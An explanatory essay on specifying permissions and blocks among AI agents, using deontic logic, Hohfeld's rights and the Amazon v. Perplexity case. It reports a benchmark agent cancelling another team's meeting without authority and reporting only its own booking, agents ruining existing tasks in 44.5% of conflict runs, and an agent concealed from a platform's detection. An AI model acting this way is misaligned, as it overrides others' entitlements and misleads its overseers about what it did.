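# How to specify which AI agent may act when another is entitled to block it

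## What permission and blocking mean among AI agents

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions such as editing code, booking rooms, spending money or releasing software. Organisations now run several agents on the same calendars, repositories and servers, and they often permit one agent to act while entitling another to stop it. They then need a specification of who may act, which is a set of rules that determines which agent, if any, may go ahead in each possible situation.

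In a hypothetical company, teams share one online service with a single release slot, so only one change can go live at a time. A repair agent, R, has a fix for a fault, and a feature agent, F, has a new function ready. A security agent, S, watches both. The company's rules are "R is permitted to release", "F is permitted to release" and "S may block a release".

Those rules leave the slot without a holder. If S stays silent, both R and F are permitted to release, and it is unclear whether silence means that S has no objection or that S has not looked yet. If S blocks R, it is also unclear whether R loses its permission or keeps it but faces an obstacle. The slot might then pass to F or stay empty until S withdraws the block. Two engineers could follow this text faithfully and build different systems, one in which R releases over S's objection and another in which no agent releases.

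Stricter wording of "may" would not close the gap, because permission does not determine which agent acts. In deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission, an act p is traditionally defined as permissible when there is no obligation to omit it, or P(p) = ¬O(¬p) (*Deontic Logic*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006). In terms of possible worlds, p is permissible if it occurs in at least one acceptable world. Let r stand for R's release and f for F's. In one acceptable world R releases and F waits, and in another the reverse happens, so P(r) and P(f) are both true. P(r and f) is false because no acceptable world has two releases in one slot. A world in which nobody releases may also be acceptable.

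### Parties, norms and blocks

*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating agents, defines a principal as the entity that an agent acts for and is accountable to. A principal can be a person, a team, an organisation, or an automated system with delegated authority. In the example, R acts for the team that keeps the service running, F for the product team and S for the security team. If all the agents in a dispute answer to one principal, that principal can decide the matter. If they answer to independent principals, none of whom has authority over the others' agents, the parties need an agreement, a policy fixed in advance or an arbiter they all accept. A company's management can usually rule between its own teams, if it answers in time, but two companies sharing a service have no common management to do so.

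A norm is a rule that permits, forbids or requires an action by a stated party under stated conditions. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright (1963), in *The Analysis of Norms*, divided the norms that somebody issues to somebody into six components:

- the character (ought, may or must not)
- the content, meaning the act itself
- the condition of application
- the authority who issues the norm
- the subject to whom it applies
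- the occasion, usually a place or a span of time

"R is permitted to release" has a character, a content and a subject from this list, but it names no authority, so nobody can check whether the person who wrote it was entitled to grant the permission. It also specifies no occasion, so it might apply only to this fault or indefinitely. Its only condition is that there is a slot to use.

An obligation to do something is a prohibition on leaving it undone. Permissions often come with obligations. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may install software on a company machine provided that it accepts a duty to notify the chief information security officer. The paper's policy language also has dispensations, which release an agent from a duty it would otherwise have.

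A block is a move by one party that stops, forbids or voids another agent's proposed action. An entitlement to block is a recognised position from which a party may make that move, which is different from having the technical means to make it. In *ClashBench*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) test agents that need a resource another task already occupies, and give them enough system privileges to shut that task down. They point out that an agent cannot tell from those privileges who owns the task or whether anyone has authorised its disruption. In one run, a user asked for an eight-seat room for a client meeting, and the agent found the only suitable room taken by a recurring team meeting. It cancelled that meeting, though nobody had entitled it to, then booked the room and reported only the booking.

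How far S's entitlement reaches depends on what kind of permission R has. Von Wright distinguished a toleration, where the authority undertakes only to leave the subject alone, from a right, where the authority also forbids others to hinder the subject. If R has only a toleration, S can block R without violating it. If R has such a right against S, then "S may block" contradicts it, and the company's rules are inconsistent. A usable specification also needs the finer distinctions that the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld drew between kinds of right.

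### Silence and default deny

Suppose F wants to do something that no rule mentions, such as restarting the service to free the slot. Whether F may do so depends on which of two notions of permission the system uses. F has weak permission if nothing forbids the restart, and strong permission only if a norm grants permission for it. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets (2020)* illustrates the difference with a set of norms about pets. One norm allows both keeping cats and not keeping them, so keeping a cat is strongly permitted. No norm mentions bobcats, so keeping a bobcat is only weakly permitted.

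Von Wright once treated permission as the absence of a prohibition, but later considered this a serious error. He argued that nobody can list every possible act because new kinds keep appearing, and that an authority that has never considered an act has not decided to allow it. The argument is fairly strong for a language-model agent with a command line, which can put together actions its operators never thought of.

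Another weakness of weak permission is that it can result from an unresolved conflict between rules. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a park where one rule forbids vehicles to enter, another requires them to enter in an emergency, and neither rule has priority. In defeasible logic, a rule's conclusion stands only if no contrary rule defeats it, so in an emergency neither the prohibition nor the duty can be proved. Entering and staying out are therefore both weakly permitted. The same thing could happen at the release slot if one norm forbids any release to which S objects and another requires R to repair faults at once. If the drafters forgot to rank these norms, R would be weakly permitted to release only because of that oversight.

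Under default deny, the system refuses an action unless something expressly permits it, so only strong permission counts. Joshi and colleagues built this rule into AgenticRei, a prototype that checks agents' actions from outside the language model. The software intercepts each tool call or message to another agent, reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource, and looks for a matching norm. It then returns permit, prohibit or default-deny. It returns default-deny if no rule matches, or if there is a timeout or an internal error. Prohibit and default-deny both block the action, but the distinction helps people reading the log, since a prohibition means that someone considered the act and refused it, while default-deny may only mean that nobody thought of it.

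Von Wright noticed that the rule "whatever is not permitted is forbidden" becomes absurd if it covers omissions as well as acts. If no norm permits R to release and no norm permits R to hold back, the rule forbids both, yet R must do one or the other. He therefore restricted the rule to acts, so an agent may always refrain from an act it has no permission to do. Default deny thus assumes that waiting is acceptable. It probably is for F, but for R, waiting does harm when the service has a live fault, and a policy engine that crashes into default deny will force R to wait at a bad moment.

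Strong permissions also have to be represented explicitly in the system. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, observe that a programmer can represent an obligation or a prohibition as a constraint on behaviour, but that this does not seem to work for a permission. A permission does not rule out any behaviour. Their example is the permission to access a resource under an access-control system. Even with default deny in force and every permission written down, R and F can both hold a permission.

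### What a finished specification must deliver

Two more terms are needed to state the goal. An agent is eligible if it meets the conditions for using the resource. The cleared agent is the one that the specification allows to act now, once every block has been counted. A finished specification then has to meet three requirements in every situation it covers:

1. No blocked action takes effect.
2. At most one agent is cleared for an exclusive resource.
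3. Some agent is cleared whenever an eligible, unblocked agent exists.

Let E be the set of eligible agents in a given situation, B the set of agents under a valid block, and C the set of cleared agents. The first requirement implies that C contains no member of B. Only eligible agents can be cleared, so C is a subset of E \ B, the set of eligible agents that are not blocked. The second requirement is that |C| ≤ 1, and the third is that C is not empty if E \ B is not empty. Together, these requirements mean that exactly one agent is cleared for the release slot if any eligible agent is unblocked, and none is cleared otherwise.

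Any two of the three requirements are easy to satisfy together. A system that refuses every agent meets the first and second, but no agent can ever act. A system that clears every unblocked agent meets the first and third, but R and F collide. A system that always clears some eligible agent, whatever S does, meets the second and third, but S's entitlement to block has no effect. When R and F are both eligible and unblocked, the requirements do not determine which goes first, and reasonable specifications will differ on the order.

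The first requirement concerns what happens on the service as well as what the rules contain, since an agent that is not cleared might act anyway. In *Regulated MAS* (multi-agent systems), Noriega, Chopra and colleagues distinguish regimentation, which makes a violation impossible, from regulation, which leaves agents able to violate a norm but gives them reasons not to. Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrate regimentation with a fence around a railway platform whose gate opens only to a valid ticket. Deployment software can act as such a gate for the release slot by accepting changes only from the cleared agent. Obligations are harder to enforce this way, because a fence can keep a traveller off the train but cannot make one board. For the same reason, the third requirement guarantees only that some agent may use the slot, which stays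 unused if the specification clears R and R does nothing.

### From social laws to shared calendars

Computer scientists worked on these problems long before language models. Deontic logic had become a full branch of symbolic logic with von Wright's papers of 1951. Researchers began to design rules for societies of programs in the 1990s, starting with Shoham and Tennenholtz's *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1992). Their *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995) developed the idea, with mobile robots as the first application. A social law is a restriction on behaviour that the designer sets in advance so that many programs can coexist. If every robot keeps to the right in a corridor, the robots don't need to negotiate and nobody needs to direct traffic. Boella and van der Torre's *The Evolution of Artificial Social Systems* (2005) similarly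 describes the purpose of social laws as minimising the need for central control and for settling conflicts as they occur.

The approach assumed that agents would obey the law they were given. Tennenholtz (1998) noted that if each agent has a different designer, some laws may be irrational for some of them to follow. Work on electronic institutions, from around 2001, dealt with this by having the environment enforce the norms. An electronic institution is a software setting, comparable to an auction house, in which agents interact under explicit norms written in a language they can interpret.

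A research field called normative multi-agent systems developed around such questions, with a symposium in 2005 and seminars at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in 2007, 2009 and 2012. Boella and colleagues defined these systems as ones in which agents can decide whether to follow the norms, and the norms specify how far agents may change them. Noriega and colleagues listed the conditions under which such regulation is worthwhile: the agents make their own decisions, may be incompetent or malicious, and can represent different principals with conflicting goals, and someone is liable for what they do. At the time, the standard examples were online marketplaces and hospital management systems.

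Language-model agents now fit that list well, but Qian and colleagues found that two common protocols for connecting them assume a single principal. These are the Model Context Protocol, through which an agent calls tools, and Agent-to-Agent, through which one agent hands tasks to others. In their example, two engineers work on the same team. One engineer's security agent sets out to patch a fault in the login code while the other's code-quality agent starts to reorganise the same files. Neither engineer has authority over the other's agent, and the protocols don't provide a way to resolve the conflict. Conflicts of authority can also arise within a single agent. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents (2026)* includes a test in which a chief executive orders a halt to new model development and an engineer asks the same agent to continue it.

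Often nobody has settled who has authority. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, observe that people who give agents long tasks tend to be much clearer about the result they want than about who may decide what along the way. A user who asks an assistant to organise a busy week may be happy for it to move a routine appointment but appalled if it cancels an important meeting.

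In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents separate requests that called for incompatible edits to the same code, although a careful programmer could satisfy both. A single agent that saw both requests satisfied them in 62% of cases. Two agents working in parallel, each unaware of the other, succeeded in 16%. Telling the agents that a peer existed made no significant difference, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. The release slot is harder in one respect, because no edit can give it to both R and F.

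Xie and colleagues studied this harder kind of conflict, in which a resource such as disk space, a meeting room or a shared balance could not also meet a second request. Across 17 models, the agent completed its own task and ruined the existing one in 44.5% of runs. Every test case contained a conflict by design, and the agents could act without asking a user for approval, so the figure does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. It does show what many agents do when they can take a resource and have no rule about who may have it. Instructing the agents to leave existing tasks alone lowered the rate but did not bring it to zero.

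## State what kind of block each party holds

The company's rule "S may block a release" could mean any of four things. It might let S interfere with R's release, give R a duty to hold back, cancel R's permission, or make R's release ineffective until S approves it.

Lawyers have the same trouble with the word "right". *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It* (Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2026) gives an example from Hungary, where citizens have a "right to know" what assets their politicians declare. Members of parliament must submit their declarations for publication whether or not a citizen asks, so the citizen has a claim to something already due. A local representative must do so only after a citizen asks, so the citizen has a power to create the duty.

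### Hohfeld's four rights

In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, Hohfeld (1913) argued that lawyers used "right" for four different relations. Each relation holds between two parties, so one party's right comes with a matching position, called its correlative, for the other.

| Right | What the holder has | Position of the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The other party owes the holder some conduct | Duty |
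| Liberty (Hohfeld's "privilege") | The holder owes the other party no duty to do otherwise | No-right |
| Power | The holder can change the other party's legal relations | Liability |
| Immunity | The other party cannot change the holder's legal relations | Disability |

If X owns some land, X has a claim that Y stay off it, and Y has a duty to stay off. X also has a liberty to walk on the land, which means only that X has no duty to Y to keep out. "Liability" here means exposure to a change and doesn't imply fault. Hohfeld's example is a Virginia statute that made certain men "liable to serve as jurors". They had no duty to serve until the court and the litigants took the steps that created one.

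Like von Wright's toleration, a liberty does not include a claim against interference. Hohfeld imagined the owners of a shrimp salad telling X to eat it if he can, while refusing to promise that they won't interfere. X then wrongs nobody by eating the salad, and an owner wrongs nobody by gripping the dish so tightly that X can't eat. Hohfeld criticised an English judge, Lord Lindley, for inferring from a man's liberty to trade with others that everyone had a duty not to prevent him. Hohfeld thought that whether a liberty should come with such a claim was a separate question of justice and policy, so the company has to decide it separately too.

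### Four kinds of block

In what follows, R and S stand in for their teams, who answer for what the agents do.

The weakest block is obstruction, where S has a liberty to get in R's way and R keeps its liberty to release. If S locks the slot before R's release arrives, the release fails; otherwise, the fix goes live. Both sequences comply with the rules, so the result depends on which happens first. Each agent also does best by rushing, R by releasing before S has finished checking and S by locking the slot before it has found anything wrong.

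S might instead have a standing claim that R not release the fix, and a power to waive that claim. R then has a duty to S from the start not to release it, as Y has a duty to X to stay off X's land, and S blocks the release by declining to waive the claim. If R releases the fix anyway, it goes live, but R has wronged S.

Under revocation, R starts with a liberty to release, meaning R has no duty not to release. S has the power to end that liberty, which puts R under such a duty. Hohfeld's examples include a seller, who can withdraw an offer until the buyer accepts it, and a donor, who can take back a gift made in expectation of death until the donor dies. S's power over a release similarly ends when the release goes live, unless the company also lets S order a rollback. The specification has to name who R owes the new duty to, which could be S or the team that runs the service.

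The last kind is withheld approval, where R's release has no effect unless S approves it. This resembles a sale of land in escrow, in which the seller keeps the title until the buyer meets certain conditions. In the escrow cases Hohfeld discussed, the buyer could meet the conditions alone, whereas here only S can meet the condition. If R tries to release without approval, the attempt fails, but R breaks no duty to S by trying.

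| S's block | R before S blocks | R after S blocks | Does a release despite the block take effect? | Who has wronged whom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | Free to release, with no claim against interference | Still free, but facing an obstacle | Yes, if R gets past the obstacle | Nobody |
| Standing claim | Under a duty to S not to release unless S waives it | Under the same duty | Yes | R has wronged S |
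| Revocation | Free to release, but exposed to revocation | Under a duty not to release | Yes, if R can still reach the service | R has wronged the party to whom it owes the duty |
| Withheld approval | Unable to make an effective release | Still unable | No | Nobody, unless another rule forbids the attempt |

The "before" column also shows whether R may act while S is silent. Under a standing claim or withheld approval, R has to wait, so S can hold up a repair just by crashing. Under obstruction or revocation, R can go ahead, so a crash of S removes the security check.

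One requirement can often take more than one of these forms. Singh (2025), in the course slides *Norms and Organizations*, gives the example of a car insurer that must approve any replacement part costing more than $500. The designer can disable the mechanic's order until the insurer approves it, which is withheld approval. Alternatively, the mechanic can owe the insurer a duty to get approval first. An order placed without approval still goes through, but the insurer can hold the mechanic to account. Singh objects to disabling the order because a mechanic may need a part urgently. R may also need to act urgently when the service is down at night and S does not answer. Withheld approval seems the better choice if a bad release would do irreversible damage, but a standing claim is probably enough if a rollback takes a minute.

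### Limits on the power to block

Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich distinguish permission to do something from the power to do it in *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question*. Under canon law, a priest who leaves the priesthood loses permission to perform sacraments but keeps the power to perform them, so a forbidden sacrament still takes effect. Computer systems tend to merge permission and power. For example, when a policy language returns "permit", the software treats that answer as both permission and ability.

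The distinction also applies to S's power to revoke. Hohfeld described a landowner who has promised Y not to sell to Z. The landowner still has the power to sell to Z, so a sale would transfer the land but wrong Y. Suppose the company tells S to revoke R's permission only after finding a security flaw. If this instruction only gives S a duty, a groundless revocation still binds R, and R's team can only complain afterwards. If the flaw is a condition of S's power, a groundless revocation leaves R's permission in place. The second version protects R better, but nobody knows whether R may release until someone establishes whether there was a flaw.

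The company can also give R an immunity. In another of Hohfeld's examples, a sheriff with a court order can sell some of a debtor's land while other parcels are exempt. R might similarly be immune from revocation when it repairs a live fault, while S keeps its power over ordinary releases. That immunity would not stop S from locking the slot, because locking the slot does not change R's legal position. Sileno and colleagues list three protections that legal writers attach to an express liberty, and R would need all of them:

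- a prohibition on interference by others, so that S must not lock the slot
- a disability on lower authorities, so that S cannot make a rule against the repair
- a power to require the institution to act, so that the deployment software must process R's release

### Claims and powers as formulas

Even "S has a claim that R not release" can mean two things, and logical notation separates them. Markovich and colleagues write O<sub>a→b</sub>φ for "a has a duty towards b that φ" and E<sub>a</sub>φ for "a sees to it that φ". Let f be the statement that R's fix is live. S's claim is then:

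O<sub>R→S</sub> ¬E<sub>R</sub> f

In words, R has a duty towards S not to see to it that the fix is live. Moving the negation gives O<sub>R→S</sub> E<sub>R</sub> ¬f, which means R has a duty towards S to see to it that the fix is not live. This duty is much more demanding, because R would also have to stop anyone else from releasing the fix.

Operators for "sees to it that" belong to a family called STIT logic. An agent sees to it that φ when its choice rules out every outcome in which φ is false. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, add operators for time, which are useful because a power is an ability to change what holds later. They write [a] for "a sees to it that", X for "at the next moment" and ◇ for "it is possible that". S's power to revoke R's permission becomes:

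◇[S] X O<sub>R</sub> ¬[R] f

In words, it is possible for S to see to it that, at the next moment, R ought not to see to it that the fix is live. The ◇ is needed because S can have the power without using it. The X is needed because, in this logic, nobody can change what an agent ought to do at the present moment. If S revokes and R releases at the same moment, R has done nothing wrong, because its duty not to release begins at the next moment.

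Rong and Ding acknowledge two weaknesses in the formula. The choice of one step is somewhat arbitrary, since an ability to change R's duties in two steps is also a power. The second weakness is that ◇ is about what S can physically do, which Hohfeld kept separate from legal power. If a network fault prevents S from sending any message, the formula is false, even though the company has not taken away S's power. Their alternative, □G′([a]φ → Xψ), means that necessarily, now and at all later times, if a sees to it that φ, then ψ holds at the next moment. This attaches a consequence to S's act whether or not S can perform it.

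Jones and Sergot's account of institutionalised power (1996) also attaches consequences to acts. As Sileno and colleagues summarise it, within an institution certain acts by certain parties count as ways of bringing about a normative state. In a university department, for example, a secretary's signature may count as the employer's signature. Withheld approval fits this account well. Within the company, a signed approval from S counts as making R's release effective, but the same message from F does not.

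The legal analogy has a limit. A land registry can ignore an unsigned deed because the deed's intended effect is purely legal. A release replaces running code, and the new code runs however the company's rules classify the release. Withholding approval therefore prevents the effect only where something can stop the agent from acting without approval, as deployment software can for the release slot. If an agent can delete a file directly, the file is gone even without S's approval, and the deletion is at most a breach.

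### Listing every position

Hohfeld described his categories in ordinary language. Stig Kanger, and later Lars Lindahl, used deontic logic and an operator for action to list every consistent combination of permissions that two parties can have over one state of affairs. They called these combinations types of right, and later writers call them normative positions. Sergot reports in *Normative Positions* that Kanger found 26 where Hohfeld had four. Lindahl found 35 of the same kind, or 127 with a finer description, and Sergot's generalised method yields 255 from the same logics.

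A drafter can get a lot from the smallest list, which covers one agent. Odelstad and Boman (2018), in *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation*, apply it to robots that collect nuclear waste, where each robot picks the act it most prefers from those the norms permit. For S and the fix, the list comes from three questions:

- May S see to it that the fix is live?
- May S see to it that the fix is not live?
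- May S stay passive and do neither?

The three questions can be answered yes or no in eight ways. Three noes is impossible because S has to do one of the three things, which leaves seven positions. The rule "S may block a release" settles only the second question. The company probably intends no, yes, yes, which lets S block the fix or stay out of the matter but not release the fix itself. If the company answers yes, yes, no, S must either release the fix or block it.

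With two agents, the logic shows what is wrong with obstruction. Sergot, adapting an example of Lindahl's, considers neighbours a and b and a fence F on their boundary. A first version of a's right to put up the fence is PE<sub>a</sub>F ∧ ¬PE<sub>b</sub>¬F. In words, a may see to it that there is a fence, and b may not see to it that there is none. Obstruction lacks that second protection and gives S a permission instead:

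PE<sub>R</sub> f ∧ PE<sub>S</sub> ¬f

This means that R may see to it that the fix is live, and S may see to it that it is not. The two permissions are consistent, but the operator E applies only to successful action. E<sub>R</sub> f implies f and E<sub>S</sub> ¬f implies ¬f, so the two agents can't both succeed. The formula does not determine which of them does.

Rong and Ding's logic is stricter because it assumes that agents choose independently, so any choice open to R can occur together with any choice open to S. If R had a choice that guaranteed f and S had one that guaranteed ¬f, they could make those choices at once, and the fix would be both live and not live. At least one of them must therefore be unable to guarantee its result. A liberty to obstruct may be only a liberty to try, so a specification must be able to distinguish guaranteeing a result from leaving it possible.

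### Ensuring a result or only admitting it

*Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (Shi, 2024) draws this distinction with two factories on a river. An existing factory upstream can dump up to 60g of a pollutant a day, and the fish die if the two factories together dump more than 100g. The city permits a new factory to dump any amount as long as the fish are not killed.

Let x be the grams the new factory dumps each day and y the grams the existing factory dumps, where y can be anything from 0 to 60. The fish survive if x + y ≤ 100. An amount x ensures their survival if this holds for every possible y, including 60, so x can be at most 40. An amount x admits their survival if it holds for at least one y, such as 0, so x can be as high as 100. For example, 20g ensures their survival because the total cannot exceed 80g, but 60g only admits it because the fish die if the existing factory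 dumps more than 40g. The city's rule sets a limit of either 40g or 100g, depending on which reading the city intended.

The existing factory is able to dump 60g. Shi does not present this figure as a legal allowance, and the calculation would be less safe if it were one. If the law capped the existing factory at 30g, the new factory could dump 70g without killing the fish, but only while the existing factory obeyed the law. An act ensures a result only if the result follows whatever the other agents do, including anything they are able but not permitted to do.

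For the release slot, the equivalent rule would be "an agent may release as long as no two releases collide". If the rule permits every release that might avoid a collision, R may release whenever F might hold back, and F may release whenever R might hold back, so both can follow the rule and still collide. If it permits only releases that ensure there is no collision, R must first take a lock that prevents F from releasing. An exclusive resource therefore needs the "ensure" reading.

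Shi distinguishes two strong permissions and two weak ones. One strong permission covers every act that ensures a result, and the other covers every act that admits of it. The corresponding weak permissions require only that at least one such act be permitted. This differs from the contrast between an express permission and the absence of a prohibition. If a contract obliges the new factory to dump at least 30g a day, the factory still has a permitted amount that ensures the fish survive, such as 35g. If the contract requires at least 50g, no permitted amount ensures survival, though 50g still admits of it.

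Shi also proves that none of the four permissions can be defined from the other three, so a rule format with a single "permit" will lose some of these distinctions. A program can check a formula in time roughly proportional to the formula's length times the size of the model, but the model can become large because it covers every combination of the agents' actions. Ten agents with three actions each have 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, combinations in a single state. The permissions apply to single steps, so a limit of one release a day needs an extension of the logic or a model whose states record earlier releases.

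### Between the formula and the software

Some of Hohfeld's own terms remain ambiguous in the notation. Rong and Ding point out that a liberty can take two forms, which for R's liberty to release are:

- ¬O<sub>R</sub>[R]¬f, meaning that R has no duty to see to it that the fix is not live
- ¬O<sub>R</sub>¬[R]f, meaning that R has no duty to refrain from seeing to it that the fix is live

The first can be true even when R is forbidden to release the fix, because R may have no duty to stop other agents from releasing it but still have a duty not to release it itself. A drafter who wants R to be free to release needs the second. Sergot notes another irregularity, which Kanger and Lindahl had already identified. S's claim that R release matches R's duty to release, but S's no-right that R release matches R's liberty *not* to release. An engineer who turns Hohfeld's scheme into code could easily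 leave out that "not".

The operators also don't cover failed attempts, because E applies only to successful ones. Sergot credits David Makinson with observing that a neighbour may infringe the right to a fence merely by trying and failing to interfere. If R tries to release after a revocation and the network drops the request, there is no breach under the claim formula, though R's team would probably still want to know about the attempt.

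None of the logics discussed here covers everything needed to specify a block. Sergot states that the theory of normative positions has no account of power and does not record to whom an agent owes a duty. Rong and Ding's logic can express a power, but it also omits the party owed, because they had no satisfactory rule for combining duties to different parties into one overall duty. If R owes S a duty to hold back and owes its own team a duty to repair the service, directed formulas, which name the party owed, can record both duties but don't determine what R should do.

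Finally, a correct formula has no effect on the service unless somebody builds it into the software. Artikis and Sergot developed a framework for writing executable specifications of permission, obligation and institutional power. They designed it for open systems, in which agents come from competing parties and nobody can inspect their internal state. But Boer and Sileno find in *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018, since revised) that systems built on language models reflect surprisingly little of the research on norms, even though the architecture of these systems allocates powers and duties.

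An agent whose permission is revoked may still be able to act. If R holds a deployment key and S's block only edits a policy file, R loses its permission but can still release. To stop the release, the software has to cancel the key or check R's current permission each time R uses it.

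## Trace each permission and refusal to someone entitled to give it

When the deployment software checks R's current permission and finds the entry "R may release the fix", it should accept the entry only if whoever wrote it had authority over releases. If F can write to the same file, F can enter a permission for itself or a refusal for R, and software that doesn't check who wrote the entry will act on it. S can stop R because the company gave the security team authority over releases.

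To check an entry, somebody has to trace its author's authority back through each party that granted it, until they reach one whose authority the system takes as given. In the company, that party is the management. The author's authority must also cover the matter the entry concerns. The product team, for example, decides what F builds but not who gets the release slot. Some acts fall under two authorities. When a customer sends a shopping agent into an online shop, the customer holds the account and the shop owns the servers, so each has some case for deciding whether the agent may enter.

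### Amazon v. Perplexity

American courts have been dealing with that situation since November 2025. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose optional agent, the Assistant, can shop from inside a user's Amazon account. According to the National Law Review, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it did not permit Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity chose not to send the user-agent string, a label that would have let Amazon detect when an agent was active and block it.

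Amazon (2025) gave its reasons in a letter to Perplexity. It complained that Comet did not offer to add products to a customer's existing delivery. It also objected that Perplexity's terms allowed the company to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security, and that hiding the agent made it harder for Amazon to manage the risk.

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, but it also allows private suits. Amazon had to show, among other things, that Perplexity had accessed its computers and had done so without authorisation.

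On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a court can make before trial if the claimant seems likely to win. She sided with Amazon on the central question, which the law firm Cooley's briefing *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) identifies as whether the user's consent was enough or the website's terms controlled.

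She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Power ran a rival social network, and Facebook users had allowed it to use their accounts. As Wu recounts in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (2026), the court held that after Facebook revoked Power's permission, Power needed authorisation from both the users, who controlled their own data and pages, and Facebook, which stored the data on its servers.

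Under the *Power Ventures* rule, an agent's provider has authorisation only if both the user and the platform authorise the agent. Perplexity had the user's authorisation but not the platform's.

The ban did not take effect as planned. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March that the Ninth Circuit had put the order on hold during Perplexity's appeal.

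### The August decision

On appeal, Amazon and Perplexity disagreed about who was using Amazon's computers. According to MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025), Amazon had argued in December that the agent exists on Perplexity's system and sends and receives the traffic even when it passes through a user's computer. Perplexity replied that its machines never entered Amazon's. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* reports that Perplexity compared the Assistant to ordinary browser features, such as autofill for addresses and card numbers.

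The Ninth Circuit agreed with Perplexity on 4 August 2026 and vacated the injunction, meaning that it cancelled it. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer. The judges took this to mean a person or a legal entity, and they regarded the Assistant as a tool. To find the person behind the tool, they looked at the route the data took:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find or buy something on Amazon.
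2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The user's browser exchanges data with Amazon.

The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help, because Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the judges distinguished *Power Ventures* because Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one.

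The court also read the statute narrowly because of the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminally liable as accomplices for telling an agent to shop.

The decision is narrow. The judges did not reach the questions of whether to overrule *Power Ventures* or whether Perplexity had authorisation. U ∧ P may still be the rule for a company that accesses a website itself. A provider might count as doing so if it had more control over its agent or if its servers contacted the website directly. The judges also only estimated Amazon's chances on the evidence so far, and they left open claims in contract and tort. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) quotes the court's disclaimer that it did not "establish a new legal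 regime governing agentic AI". The judges add in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users.

### What has happened since

Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless". The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

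Ten days later, Amazon started to block Muse, a new agent from Meta, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw pop-ups saying that its use violated Amazon's conditions. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accused Muse of not identifying itself and of apparently capturing customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords and payment methods from secure storage without seeing them.

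On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit. Constantin says both of Amazon's moves that month relied on contract law instead of hacking law. Perplexity asked for dismissal at a hearing on 20 November, where the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). By 1 December the judge had cut some of the amended suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). Under the August reasoning, the answer could differ between versions of the same agent that route their traffic differently.

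In the earlier terms for kinds of block, Amazon tried to establish a revocation that would put Perplexity in breach of a federal statute. For now it has weaker blocks. It may have a standing claim against its own customers, under the conditions they accepted, that they not send agents into the store. It can also obstruct agents, as it did with Muse, but only those it can detect, which partly explains why Amazon and Perplexity fought over a label.

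### Whose word should be final

Amazon's best argument is that a business should be able to choose its intermediaries. Its spokesperson, quoted in The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026), said that food delivery apps and online travel agencies ordinarily need the businesses they deal with to opt in. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, makes a security argument in comments on McCarthy's article. He points out that server operators need the power to refuse so they can fend off attacks, though he expects them to claim more of that power than they need.

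On the other side, the customer already has a right to use the account, and the agent only changes how they use it. Courthouse News' *Perplexity AI asks Ninth Circuit to allow shopping tool on Amazon* reports that Perplexity's lawyer told the appeals judges Amazon wanted customers to reach its site "its preferred way". EFF, a digital rights group that advises software developers, welcomed the ruling because large companies often use the CFAA to threaten makers of user tools. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Part of that evidence was that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product, a risk the customer seems entitled to take.

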